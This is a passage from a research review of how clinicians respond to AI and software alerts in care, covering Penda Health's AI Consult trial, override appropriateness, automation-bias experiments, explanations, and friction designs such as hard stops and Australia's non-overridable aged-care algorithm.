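*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) is the most informative study of whether clinicians respond to alerts. It tested AI Consult, an assistant that uses a language model to check a clinician's notes for mistakes during the visit, at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. OpenAI, which made the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

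Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only if the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's reviewers also found many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct advice. Penda therefore rebuilt AI Consult so that clinicians did not have to request advice.

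In the new version, the software sends the notes to the model whenever the clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action:

- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to read the advice.
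- Red means a possible safety problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but can then leave the decision unchanged.

A red warning is therefore a soft stop. The assistant has no numerical risk score, so Penda set the boundary between the colours by giving the model written instructions and examples of each. In the examples, missing vital signs warranted a red warning because Penda considered an examination incomplete without them. In early tests, the assistant also gave too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history. These warnings were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to change their note-taking drastically, so Penda made the instructions more lenient. Penda later stopped the assistant from asking for tests that the clinics didn't offer.

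Some unwanted alerts came from how the software triggered its checks rather than from Penda's alert thresholds. In one early version, acknowledging a red warning counted as finishing a section of the notes, which triggered another check, and sometimes another red warning, before the clinician had finished writing. Late checks were also a problem because, by the time the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o, now several generations old, partly because it responded quickly.

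For the study, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the assistant. The analysis covered nearly 40,000 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025, with 57 clinicians in the group that had access and 49 in the group that did not. The assistant also ran silently for the second group and recorded the warnings it would have shown, so Penda could see how often a problem would have gone unresolved without a warning.

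Its main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one part of the notes was still red at its last check. At first this was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the warnings made almost no difference to how many visits ended with an unresolved problem. Clinicians had to acknowledge every red pop-up, so a log of acknowledgements would have shown perfect compliance even when problems were left unresolved.

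Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings, judged that most were good, and set out to change how clinicians responded. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and shared cases in which a warning had improved care. Clinicians saw their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. Penda also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, since a warning about a medicine is little use once the patient has collected it. Engineers had meanwhile fixed a fault that slowed the assistant when many people used it at once, cutting the average response time to under three seconds.

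The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among those who did not. Coaching, peer comparison and faster software overlapped, so the study can't separate their effects. It does show that clinicians can largely ignore alerts in one month and act on many more soon afterwards, even though the underlying model was the same.

Part of the fall came from clinicians making fewer of the mistakes that trigger red warnings. The share of visits in which a first check was red dropped from 45% to 35% in the group with access, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the group without it. An ordinary override rate would not measure this benefit, and could even make it look like a failure. If clinicians learn to avoid the obvious problems, the remaining warnings will be more debatable, and clinicians may reasonably override a larger share of them.

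The improvement was also uneven. The tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates cut them from about 20% to zero or nearly zero by the end of the study. Among those with the highest rates, early progress reversed towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have generally disengaged. A hospital that checked only its average could miss a small group of clinicians who ignore nearly everything.

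Resolving the warnings may have mattered, at least for treatment decisions. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had access to the assistant. They found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment check ended red and 34% of those where it ended green. For decisions about tests, the error rate did not clearly differ by colour, so ignoring those warnings may have made little difference.

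Clinicians with access to the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the comparison group in the main study period. In the first month, when they left almost as many warnings unresolved as the comparison group, they made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had access said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, which was not a significant difference.

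Managers were rewarding clinicians for a low left-in-red rate, which could have encouraged them to clear warnings rather than improve care. The assistant reads only the notes, so a clinician might turn a warning green by writing more without changing the care. The independent doctors also saw only the notes, so their ratings can't fully rule this out.

### How use changes over time

Penda's clinicians responded to more warnings as the weeks passed, but doctors using MedGuard accepted its suggestions less often over time, falling from 72% of flagged prescriptions at the start of 2023 to 51% by the later months, when the rate levelled off. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors had learned to avoid the obvious omissions, leaving the harder cases. If so, the acceptance rate fell because doctors were prescribing better.

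The fall has other possible explanations. Only 17 doctors used MedGuard in the early stage, compared with 44 by December, and the early users may have been keener on it. Surgeons, who accepted none of its suggestions, joined in March. Doctors may also have grown tired of the alerts. Following the same doctors from January to December would help separate a change in behaviour from a change in who was using the software. The study also had no silent comparison group like the one Penda used to find that its clinicians were making fewer mistakes to begin with.

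Henry and colleagues report that clinicians' use of TREWS remained high at all five hospitals over two years, but they caution that use of other systems may not stay as high.

Newton and colleagues reviewed 67 papers on decision support in hospitals, covering periods from the first days of use to 18 years later. They grouped the reasons people gave for using or not using the software by how long the hospital had had it. The software's usefulness and fit with the working day mattered at every stage. Its perceived effects on care came up more often in the first year, while clinicians' own confidence and habits came up more often after six months. Reports of people working around the software's limitations appeared after five years.

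Workarounds make long-term figures harder to trust. If a doctor learns to enter an order in a way that avoids an alert, the override rate falls even though the doctor is giving the software less attention.

The review can't show whether use typically rises or falls, because only five of the papers reported results from more than one period. The rest covered one system at one point after its introduction. Comparing newer systems with older ones wouldn't reliably show the trend either, because those still in use after five years are the ones hospitals chose to keep. Nearly half of the single-period results come from the first six months, and Penda's experience suggests that even the first two months can differ considerably. About half of the papers relied on surveys or questionnaires, and only 19% analysed data from the system itself.

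### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| System | Setting | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication alerts, all types | Outpatient practices | 157,483 alerts | 53% overridden |
| Medication alerts, three types | US teaching hospital | Allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts | 73% overridden |
| Drug-allergy alerts | 9,111 patients in 2023 | 101,492 alerts | 99% overridden |
| MedGuard | Outpatient clinics, Taiwan | 10,006 flagged prescriptions | 57% with a suggestion accepted |
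| MedAware | Hospital medical ward | Alerts | 43% accepted, with the prescription changed |
| TREWS | Five US hospitals | 31,591 alerts | 89% evaluated |
| TREWS | Five US hospitals | About 28,100 evaluated alerts | 38% confirmed as sepsis |
| Epic's sepsis model | Yale New Haven Health | More than 140,000 alerts | 13% acknowledged |
| AI Consult | 15 clinics in Nairobi | Visits by clinicians who saw the warnings | 20% left in red, after coaching |

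Averaging figures like these would not show how often clinicians reject software, because it would mix overrides with non-responses. For example, combining the outpatient overrides with Yale's unacknowledged alerts gives a "rejection rate" of 69%, which doesn't accurately describe either group.

Even if all the figures were converted to a share of alerts, they would not be comparable, because most lack a baseline. When a doctor accepts an alert about a prescription they were about to correct anyway, the correction is still credited to the software in the log. AI Consult is the only system in the table with a comparison group that shows what clinicians would have done without the warnings. Its 20% is more informative because it can be compared with that group's 40%.

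The rates also depend on how selective the software is. A hospital can usually raise its acceptance rate by alerting only in the clearest cases, but the software will then miss more patients. Readers therefore can't tell from MedAware's 43% and TREWS's 38% which product clinicians trusted more, or which group of clinicians was more willing to follow alerts.

A hospital can still learn a lot from its own figures if it keeps the definition, the threshold and the mix of alerts the same from month to month. It needs separate counts of the alerts that staff saw, answered and acted on, and of the patients involved. Running the software silently for some clinicians, as Penda did, also helps, because without that comparison the hospital can't tell whether a change in the rate came from the patients, the staff or the software.

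## Are clinicians' overrides right, and do explanations help?

Overrides improve on the software's decisions only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. The override rate doesn't measure this because it counts corrections and new mistakes together.

### When overriding beats the software alone

Suppose the software makes one recommendation per case, and each recommendation is either right or wrong. Let a be the share that are right, h the chance that a clinician corrects a wrong one, and f the chance that a clinician spoils a right one. The final decision is right if the software was right and the clinician went along with it, or if the software was wrong and the clinician corrected it. Combined accuracy is therefore

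a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The software alone would score a, so overriding helps only if

(1 − a)h > a × f

Suppose software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. If clinicians wrongly override 5% of its correct recommendations, they introduce 45 mistakes. To improve overall accuracy, they must correct more than 45 of the 100 wrong recommendations, so h, the share of wrong recommendations they correct, must exceed 0.45. If they corrected 60, accuracy would rise from 90% to 91.5%.

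If the software is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, clinicians who wrongly override the same 5% of its correct answers introduce 49 errors, and there are only 20 mistakes to correct. Even if they caught all 20, they would do worse than the software alone. However high h is, overrides can improve on the software only if f is about 2% or less.

| Software accuracy (a) | Right recommendations spoiled (f) | Wrong ones that clinicians must correct (h) |
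|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | More than 45% |
| 95% | 5% | More than 95% |
| 98% | 5% | Impossible |
| 98% | 2% | More than 98% |
| 98% | 1% | More than 49% |

This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If they aren't, each side of the inequality has to be multiplied by the harm per mistake. For example, if the 98% accurate software's mistakes are five times as harmful as those clinicians introduce, correcting 10 of its 20 mistakes outweighs spoiling 49 right recommendations. If clinicians' mistakes are instead three times as harmful as the software's, then even at 90% accuracy, the 45 they introduce outweigh the benefit of correcting all 100 of the software's.

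In terms of overrides alone, the same condition is that more than half must be appropriate if all mistakes are equally harmful. If wrongly overriding does ten times as much harm as wrongly accepting, the share must exceed ten in eleven, or about 91%. A hospital can check this by reviewing a sample of its overrides, without knowing a, h or f.

### Reviews of medication overrides

Researchers have done many reviews of whether clinicians' overrides of medication alerts were appropriate. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses usually compare each override with the patient's chart, using criteria based on published guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

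Three of those studies show how much the answer depends on the type of alert. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* covers the two million outpatient orders described earlier. Nanji and colleagues studied the 793-bed teaching hospital, and the third study took place in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

| Type of alert | Outpatients: appropriate overrides | Teaching hospital: appropriate overrides | Intensive care: appropriate overrides |
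|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 92% | 97% | 83% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | Not studied |
| Interaction between two drugs | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26% | 14% |
| Patient's kidney function | 12% | 2% | 88% |
| All types studied | 53% | About 60% | 82% |

On a simple count, overriding did more good than harm in all three settings, though only by a small margin among outpatients. But the totals include some types of alert that clinicians would have done better to accept every time. At the teaching hospital, reviewers approved only about one in 50 overrides of kidney alerts. In intensive care, reviewers approved most such overrides, largely because half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned potassium or magnesium and had little clinical importance.

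Overrides can be rare and still be mostly inappropriate. The intensive care staff overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides inappropriate.

The intensive care study also measured harm to patients. Between July 2016 and April 2017, clinicians overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts, and two pharmacists judged whether 2,448 of those overrides were appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' judgments, checked whether the drug had injured the patient. They found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

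The sixfold difference is good evidence that the reviewers' judgements reflect real differences in risk, but it doesn't prove that the overrides caused the injuries. The reviewers classed 52 of the 56 injuries as only possibly due to the drug, and many were changes on a heart tracing. An earlier intensive care study, *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017), found even less harm. It reviewed more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven injuries, which were again more likely after inappropriate overrides.

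Clinicians are often right to override because so many alerts are irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts from an emergency department, of which doctors had accepted about half, and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure is probably lower than for alerts in general. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled drug-interaction overrides from the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode most often, and found 68% appropriate. Many of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

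That 68% is hard to reconcile with the 12% for outpatient interaction alerts in the table, since both studies covered 2009 to 2011. They included different alerts and may have applied different criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied their criteria consistently. If a study's criteria count "will monitor" as a good reason, its reviewers can both approve an override that another team would reject.

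### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Most of these reviews examine only overrides, so they miss wrong advice that clinicians accepted. To measure how often clinicians catch mistakes, researchers have to know which recommendations are wrong, so some have deliberately included wrong ones.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources. Half the doctors saw the original recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

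Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the damage in those cases was probably about twice the average. The advice was optional, but about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

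*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the researchers presented as an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
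|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group usually gave the wrong grade when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists may have learned to trust the system after seeing ten correct suggestions in a row, though they would also learn to trust an accurate product in practice.

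AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer experiment that used a commercial product's own mistakes. Ten people read mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. In the 14 cases where the software missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those images slightly less closely with AI.

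False alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy cases in which the software marked something as suspicious, up from 21% without AI. The software displayed a suspicion score beside each mark, so low scores may have reassured them. A single value of h can therefore be misleading, since clinicians may catch false alarms far better than misses. The overall effect would be much smaller in ordinary screening than in this experiment, where two-thirds of the cases were cancers and the software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers.

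Two pathology studies counted how often AI advice changed a reading for better or worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings. In 477 of them, a pathologist who had been wrong without AI was right with it, and accuracy fell in only 32. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) covers 560 readings in which experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. They changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and making 38 new ones. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

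The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work.

### Doctors who ignored wrong advice

Clinicians don't always follow wrong advice. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) examined when to switch hospital patients from intravenous antibiotics to tablets. Switching early can benefit patients and hospitals, but doctors are often reluctant.

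The study enrolled 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals. After an interview about prescribing and AI, each worked through 12 written cases and decided whether the patient could switch. For some cases they saw only the patient's data and a national decision aid. For the others they also saw recommendations from an AI model and from a second program that followed guidelines, with explanations on optional pages. The researchers had designed some cases so that the AI's recommendation was wrong.

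The clinicians could identify and ignore wrong recommendations, and most of their decisions were similar with and without the software. They took about two and a half minutes per case either way. Where the software made a significant difference, it made clinicians less willing to switch (odds ratio 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). The clearest change came in a case where both programs advised against switching. Most clinicians without the software chose to switch, while most with it did not.

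Half the participants disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions. They may have been right about most of their cases, but the result is a reason not to rely on clinicians' accounts of how strongly software influences them.

CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, a summary from the research network behind the study, presents the result as a challenge to concerns about automation bias. That conclusion is too strong for a study of 42 people recruited partly through personal contacts. A third specialised in infectious diseases, and all were answering a familiar yes-or-no question with a decision aid on the screen. By contrast, the doctors in Pakistan had to list diagnoses, a task where a fluent wrong answer can fill a gap in the doctor's own thinking.

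The software also influenced clinicians only when its advice was cautious, though they told interviewers that prescribing was already cautious. If such advice is wrong, the patient stays on a drip for longer than necessary. CAMO-Net's researchers want trials with real patients before hospitals adopt the system widely. Those trials would help to show how often this happens.

### Explanations that few people open

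Regulators ask for explanations partly so that clinicians can spot bad advice, but this only works if clinicians read them. In the antibiotic study, participants opened the AI's explanation only 9% of the times it was available. Just over half opened one at least once, so most seem to have tried the feature and then stopped using it. When they opened an explanation, it took up about a quarter of their time on the case. Like the TREWS users who had no time for the importance markings, they may have decided that it wasn't worth the delay.

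A low opening rate doesn't show that explanations are useless to those who read them. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians who see them. They gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Participants judged some cases without AI, some with an ordinary model and some with a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. Half the participants also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

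| Advice | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | Not applicable |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Explanations recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the areas highlighted in the explanations showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician may not recognise that as a warning without some knowledge of how image models go wrong.

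Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites textbooks, guidelines and case reports. Forty-six doctors answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answers.

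When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it and in 34% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small and the supporting sources weren't randomly assigned, but the difference is very large.

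The doctors still had good reason to pay attention to the sources. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting source, compared with 66% of the others. A citation is therefore useful evidence that an answer is right, which also makes wrong answers with citations persuasive.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, also found that explanations can increase trust, including trust in incorrect recommendations. In an experiment cited by *AI Consilium* (2026), explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

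One reason may be that clinicians look for reassurance. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through difficult cases with AI tools. The clinicians tended to skim a language model's answer for a single detail that confirmed their view and then move on. They examined the reasoning more critically when the researchers laid it out visually, although the study did not measure whether this made their decisions more accurate.

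Telling clinicians when to be suspicious may help more than explaining every answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, six cases and advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a score and traffic-light colour based on the average of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal may work less well outside the trial, because other models can probably spot a planted error more easily than one that all the models tend to make.

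### AI alone against AI with a doctor

If clinicians often reject good advice and accept bad advice, a strong AI system might do better without them. Researchers have tested this by comparing the scores of doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone on the same cases.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored much higher than the doctors who had access to it. In a second trial, 92 doctors made decisions about treatment and further tests. Rahdari and colleagues reported that those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

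The 2024 result may have arisen because doctors did not know how to question the model well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore built a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with the doctor's, pointed out disagreements and criticised both. They tested it with 70 doctors in a randomised trial published in 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Some doctors saw the model's output before giving their own opinion, and others saw it afterwards.

 

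| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% (median) | No significant improvement | 92% (median) |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 88% |

The redesigned system helped doctors considerably, and the remaining gap between them and the AI alone could be due to chance. But the doctors did not measurably improve on the AI's score. The second opinion was also less independent than it looked. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the model answered first.

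The last figure in the table and all the terms in the formula come from counts that Chanda and colleagues report. CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, so a is 87.5%. Doctors ended up wrong in 67 of those 644, so f is about 10%. They ended up right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, so h is about 34%. To match CORA's accuracy, they would have needed to be right in 67 of those 92, or 73%.

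They fell short mainly because doctors who started with a wrong answer failed to adopt CORA's right one, which happened in 61 of the 67 spoiled decisions. Automation bias was a smaller factor, as doctors abandoned a right answer for CORA's wrong one only 17 times. When the doctor and CORA both started out wrong, which happened 44 times, the doctor never reached the right answer.

Better models make the condition harder to meet. The doctors in this study used a version of CORA built on Llama 4 Scout, while a version built on GPT-5 scored 93% on a larger set of similar questions. If doctors still changed 10% of right answers to wrong ones when using software that accurate, they would score below the software even if they corrected all its mistakes. They might well defer more to a better system, which would lower f but probably also h.

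### What the comparisons leave out

These trials remove the doctor's main advantage, which is information that the software lacks. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and decided which findings to include, so the doctor and the model have the same information. On a ward, a doctor who can see that the patient looks much better may correct mistakes that no reader of the case could catch. Everett and colleagues treat their results as a source of hypotheses to test in real care.

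However, written cases also give doctors more time than they have at work. Participants in that trial spent more than ten minutes on each case, far longer than a nurse can usually spend on a sepsis alert. Working at the bedside could therefore raise h, because clinicians have more information, or lower it, because they have less time. These trials can't show which effect is larger.

Trials with real patients have not yet settled whether clinicians' overrides are right. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a trial with more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, in which the tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. Because clinicians used the tool as support, the trial provides little evidence of how it would have performed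 without them.

Another reply is that accuracy scores don't measure how serious each mistake is. A clinician who wrongly overrides several minor recommendations but stops one fatal overdose may lower the accuracy score and still make care safer. This is a good reason to keep overrides for software whose rare mistakes can be catastrophic. It doesn't justify overriding in general, because clinicians' mistakes can be serious too, as the injuries in intensive care suggest.

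Accuracy can also change after a hospital installs the software, for example because of an equipment upgrade like those in the Scottish breast screening study. If the software is 98% accurate, clinicians who wrongly override 5% of its correct recommendations will make results worse overall, even if they catch every mistake. If its accuracy falls to 90%, the same clinicians will improve results if they catch at least 46% of its mistakes. A hospital that had removed the override because of the original test results would not have that protection when accuracy fell.

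Clinicians' ability to protect patients depends on whether they notice the change. After months of good advice, they may be as trusting as the radiologists who had seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Their overrides are more likely to help when they have a specific reason, such as a finding the software did not have, than when they have only a general feeling that the advice is wrong.

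## What happens when overriding is penalised, made harder or impossible?

Hospitals and vendors that think clinicians override too often can make overriding slower, more visible or impossible. This improves care only if it prevents enough bad overrides without preventing too many good ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, clinicians wrongly overrode 45 correct recommendations and corrected 60 wrong ones, a net gain of 15 correct decisions. A prompt that stopped two-thirds of the bad overrides and one-third of the good ones would raise the net gain to 25, but one that stopped half of each would cut it to 7 or 8.

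Some obstacles to overriding are outside the software. A nurse who can dismiss an alert with one click may still follow it if a wrong dismissal could lead to discipline or a lawsuit.

### Degrees of friction

Friction here means the effort it takes to act against the software. The table runs from the least to the most.

| Design | What a clinician must do to act against it | Example |
|---|---|---|
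| Passive notice | Nothing | AI Consult's yellow bell in Nairobi |
| Soft stop | Acknowledge the message | AI Consult's red pop-up |
| Required reason (a stricter soft stop) | Explain the decision in the record | A prompt to doctors prescribing needless antibiotics |
| Second sign-off | Get a colleague or manager to agree | A sepsis alert that a nurse may dismiss only with a doctor's approval |
| Hard stop | Find another route, such as calling the pharmacy | A block on ordering two drugs that interact |
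| No override | Accept the result, and perhaps appeal later | Australia's algorithm for home-care funding |

A pharmacist or senior doctor may still be able to approve an order after a hard stop, but if the tool allows no override, nobody involved in the patient's care can replace its result.

Hospitals can make alerts harder to override when the risk is more severe. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One showed every alert in the same way, while the other used a hard stop for the most severe interactions and gentler alerts for the rest. Clinicians at the second hospital complied with 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the first, but this is little evidence about their judgement because the hard stop gave them no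 way to proceed. Moderately severe alerts, which clinicians at both hospitals could override, give a more informative comparison, with 29% compliance with tiers and 10% without. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but alert fatigue would be expected to produce such a gap.

### Blocking an order or asking for a reason

The best-known test of a hard stop ended early because the stop delayed treatment. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomised nearly 2,000 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can cause bleeding by strengthening warfarin's effect. The software all but blocked half the clinicians from ordering the two drugs together,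 while the rest followed the hospitals' usual practice.

Clinicians shown the near-hard stop abandoned the order after 111 of 194 alerts (57%), compared with 20 of 148 (14%) in the other group. But the researchers stopped the trial after finding that the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic immediately and two who needed warfarin immediately.

Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2%, which might be acceptable if the block prevented enough serious bleeding. The trial measured prescribing, so we can't tell from it whether the block did. The trial shows why a block is riskier than a warning. A doctor who wrongly ignores a warning at least meant to prescribe the drug the patient gets, but a wrong block leaves the patient without a drug the doctor knows they need until someone who can lift it is found.

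Asking for slightly more effort may achieve nothing, though. In a companion trial, the same team tested an alert about combining warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Some clinicians had to respond to a customised message before continuing, while others saw an ordinary passive one. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the customised alerts and 28% of the passive ones. An extra click seems to be too little effort to change a decision a doctor has already made.

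A written reason can have much more effect if other people will read it. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, randomised 47 practices with 248 clinicians in Boston and Los Angeles. They studied visits for illnesses that antibiotics do not help, such as colds and acute bronchitis. In some practices, a clinician who prescribed an antibiotic anyway had to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record showed that they had given no justification.

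Over 18 months, needless prescribing fell from 23.2% of these visits to 5.2% in practices with the justification prompt. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices without any of the trial's interventions, so the prompt itself reduced needless prescribing by about seven percentage points. Clinicians could still prescribe, and those with a good reason only had to write a sentence.

The effect faded after the prompt was removed. A year after the trial ended, the rate in the justification practices had risen from 6.1% to 10.2%, while the rate in the comparison practices had fallen from 14.2% to 11.8%, so the gap had shrunk from about eight percentage points to less than two. The prompt had apparently worked by reminding doctors that colleagues might be looking, rather than by changing what they believed about antibiotics.

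The two trials tested friction on different kinds of decision, which explains part of the difference in their results. Meeker and colleagues chose illnesses for which the prescription was almost always wrong, so nearly every decision they deterred was a mistake. The warfarin alert covered a drug combination that is usually unwise but occasionally needed urgently. Most alerts from a sepsis model are false, so requiring nurses to justify every dismissal would mostly add work to correct decisions.

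### An Australian algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

In August 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's programme *Four Corners* examined the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which determines how much government-funded help older Australians get at home. The tool has no override for its main decisions. It allocates care rather than diagnosing or treating anyone, and the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) report *Aged care single assessment system* describes its algorithm as rules-based. The IAT is therefore quite different from a learned sepsis model, but both raise the question of whether trained staff should be able to overrule them.

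An assessor visits or calls the older person and records their health, mobility and circumstances, using up to 11 clinically validated tests. The algorithm then assigns a funding level based on what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complex. A separate algorithm sets their priority in the queue.

The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing restricted overrides from 1 November 2025, according to internal papers it released under freedom-of-information law (2026). Assessors could still override the algorithm to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, but they had to accept its result for ongoing help at home.

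The software kept its override function, which asked for a reason, but the department told assessors not to use it to move someone from one level to another, such as from level 3 to level 4. It planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with assessment organisations when managing their contracts, which were worth A$1.5 billion over five years. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted, but an organisation that depends on such a contract has a strong reason to discourage its staff from using the override.

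The department argued that people with similar needs should get similar funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. This fairness argument is a serious one, because discretion can favour people with sympathetic assessors or persistent families. The department also pointed out that the Aged Care Rules 2025 set criteria for each level and did not let assessors assign a different one. That explains why assessors had to comply, but not why the government wrote the rules that way.

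### Evidence for removing the override

The department had tested the assessment questions on 22,002 people in 2023 and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. In its review, which is among the released papers, Taylor Fry considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments, but not whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it directly affect funding.

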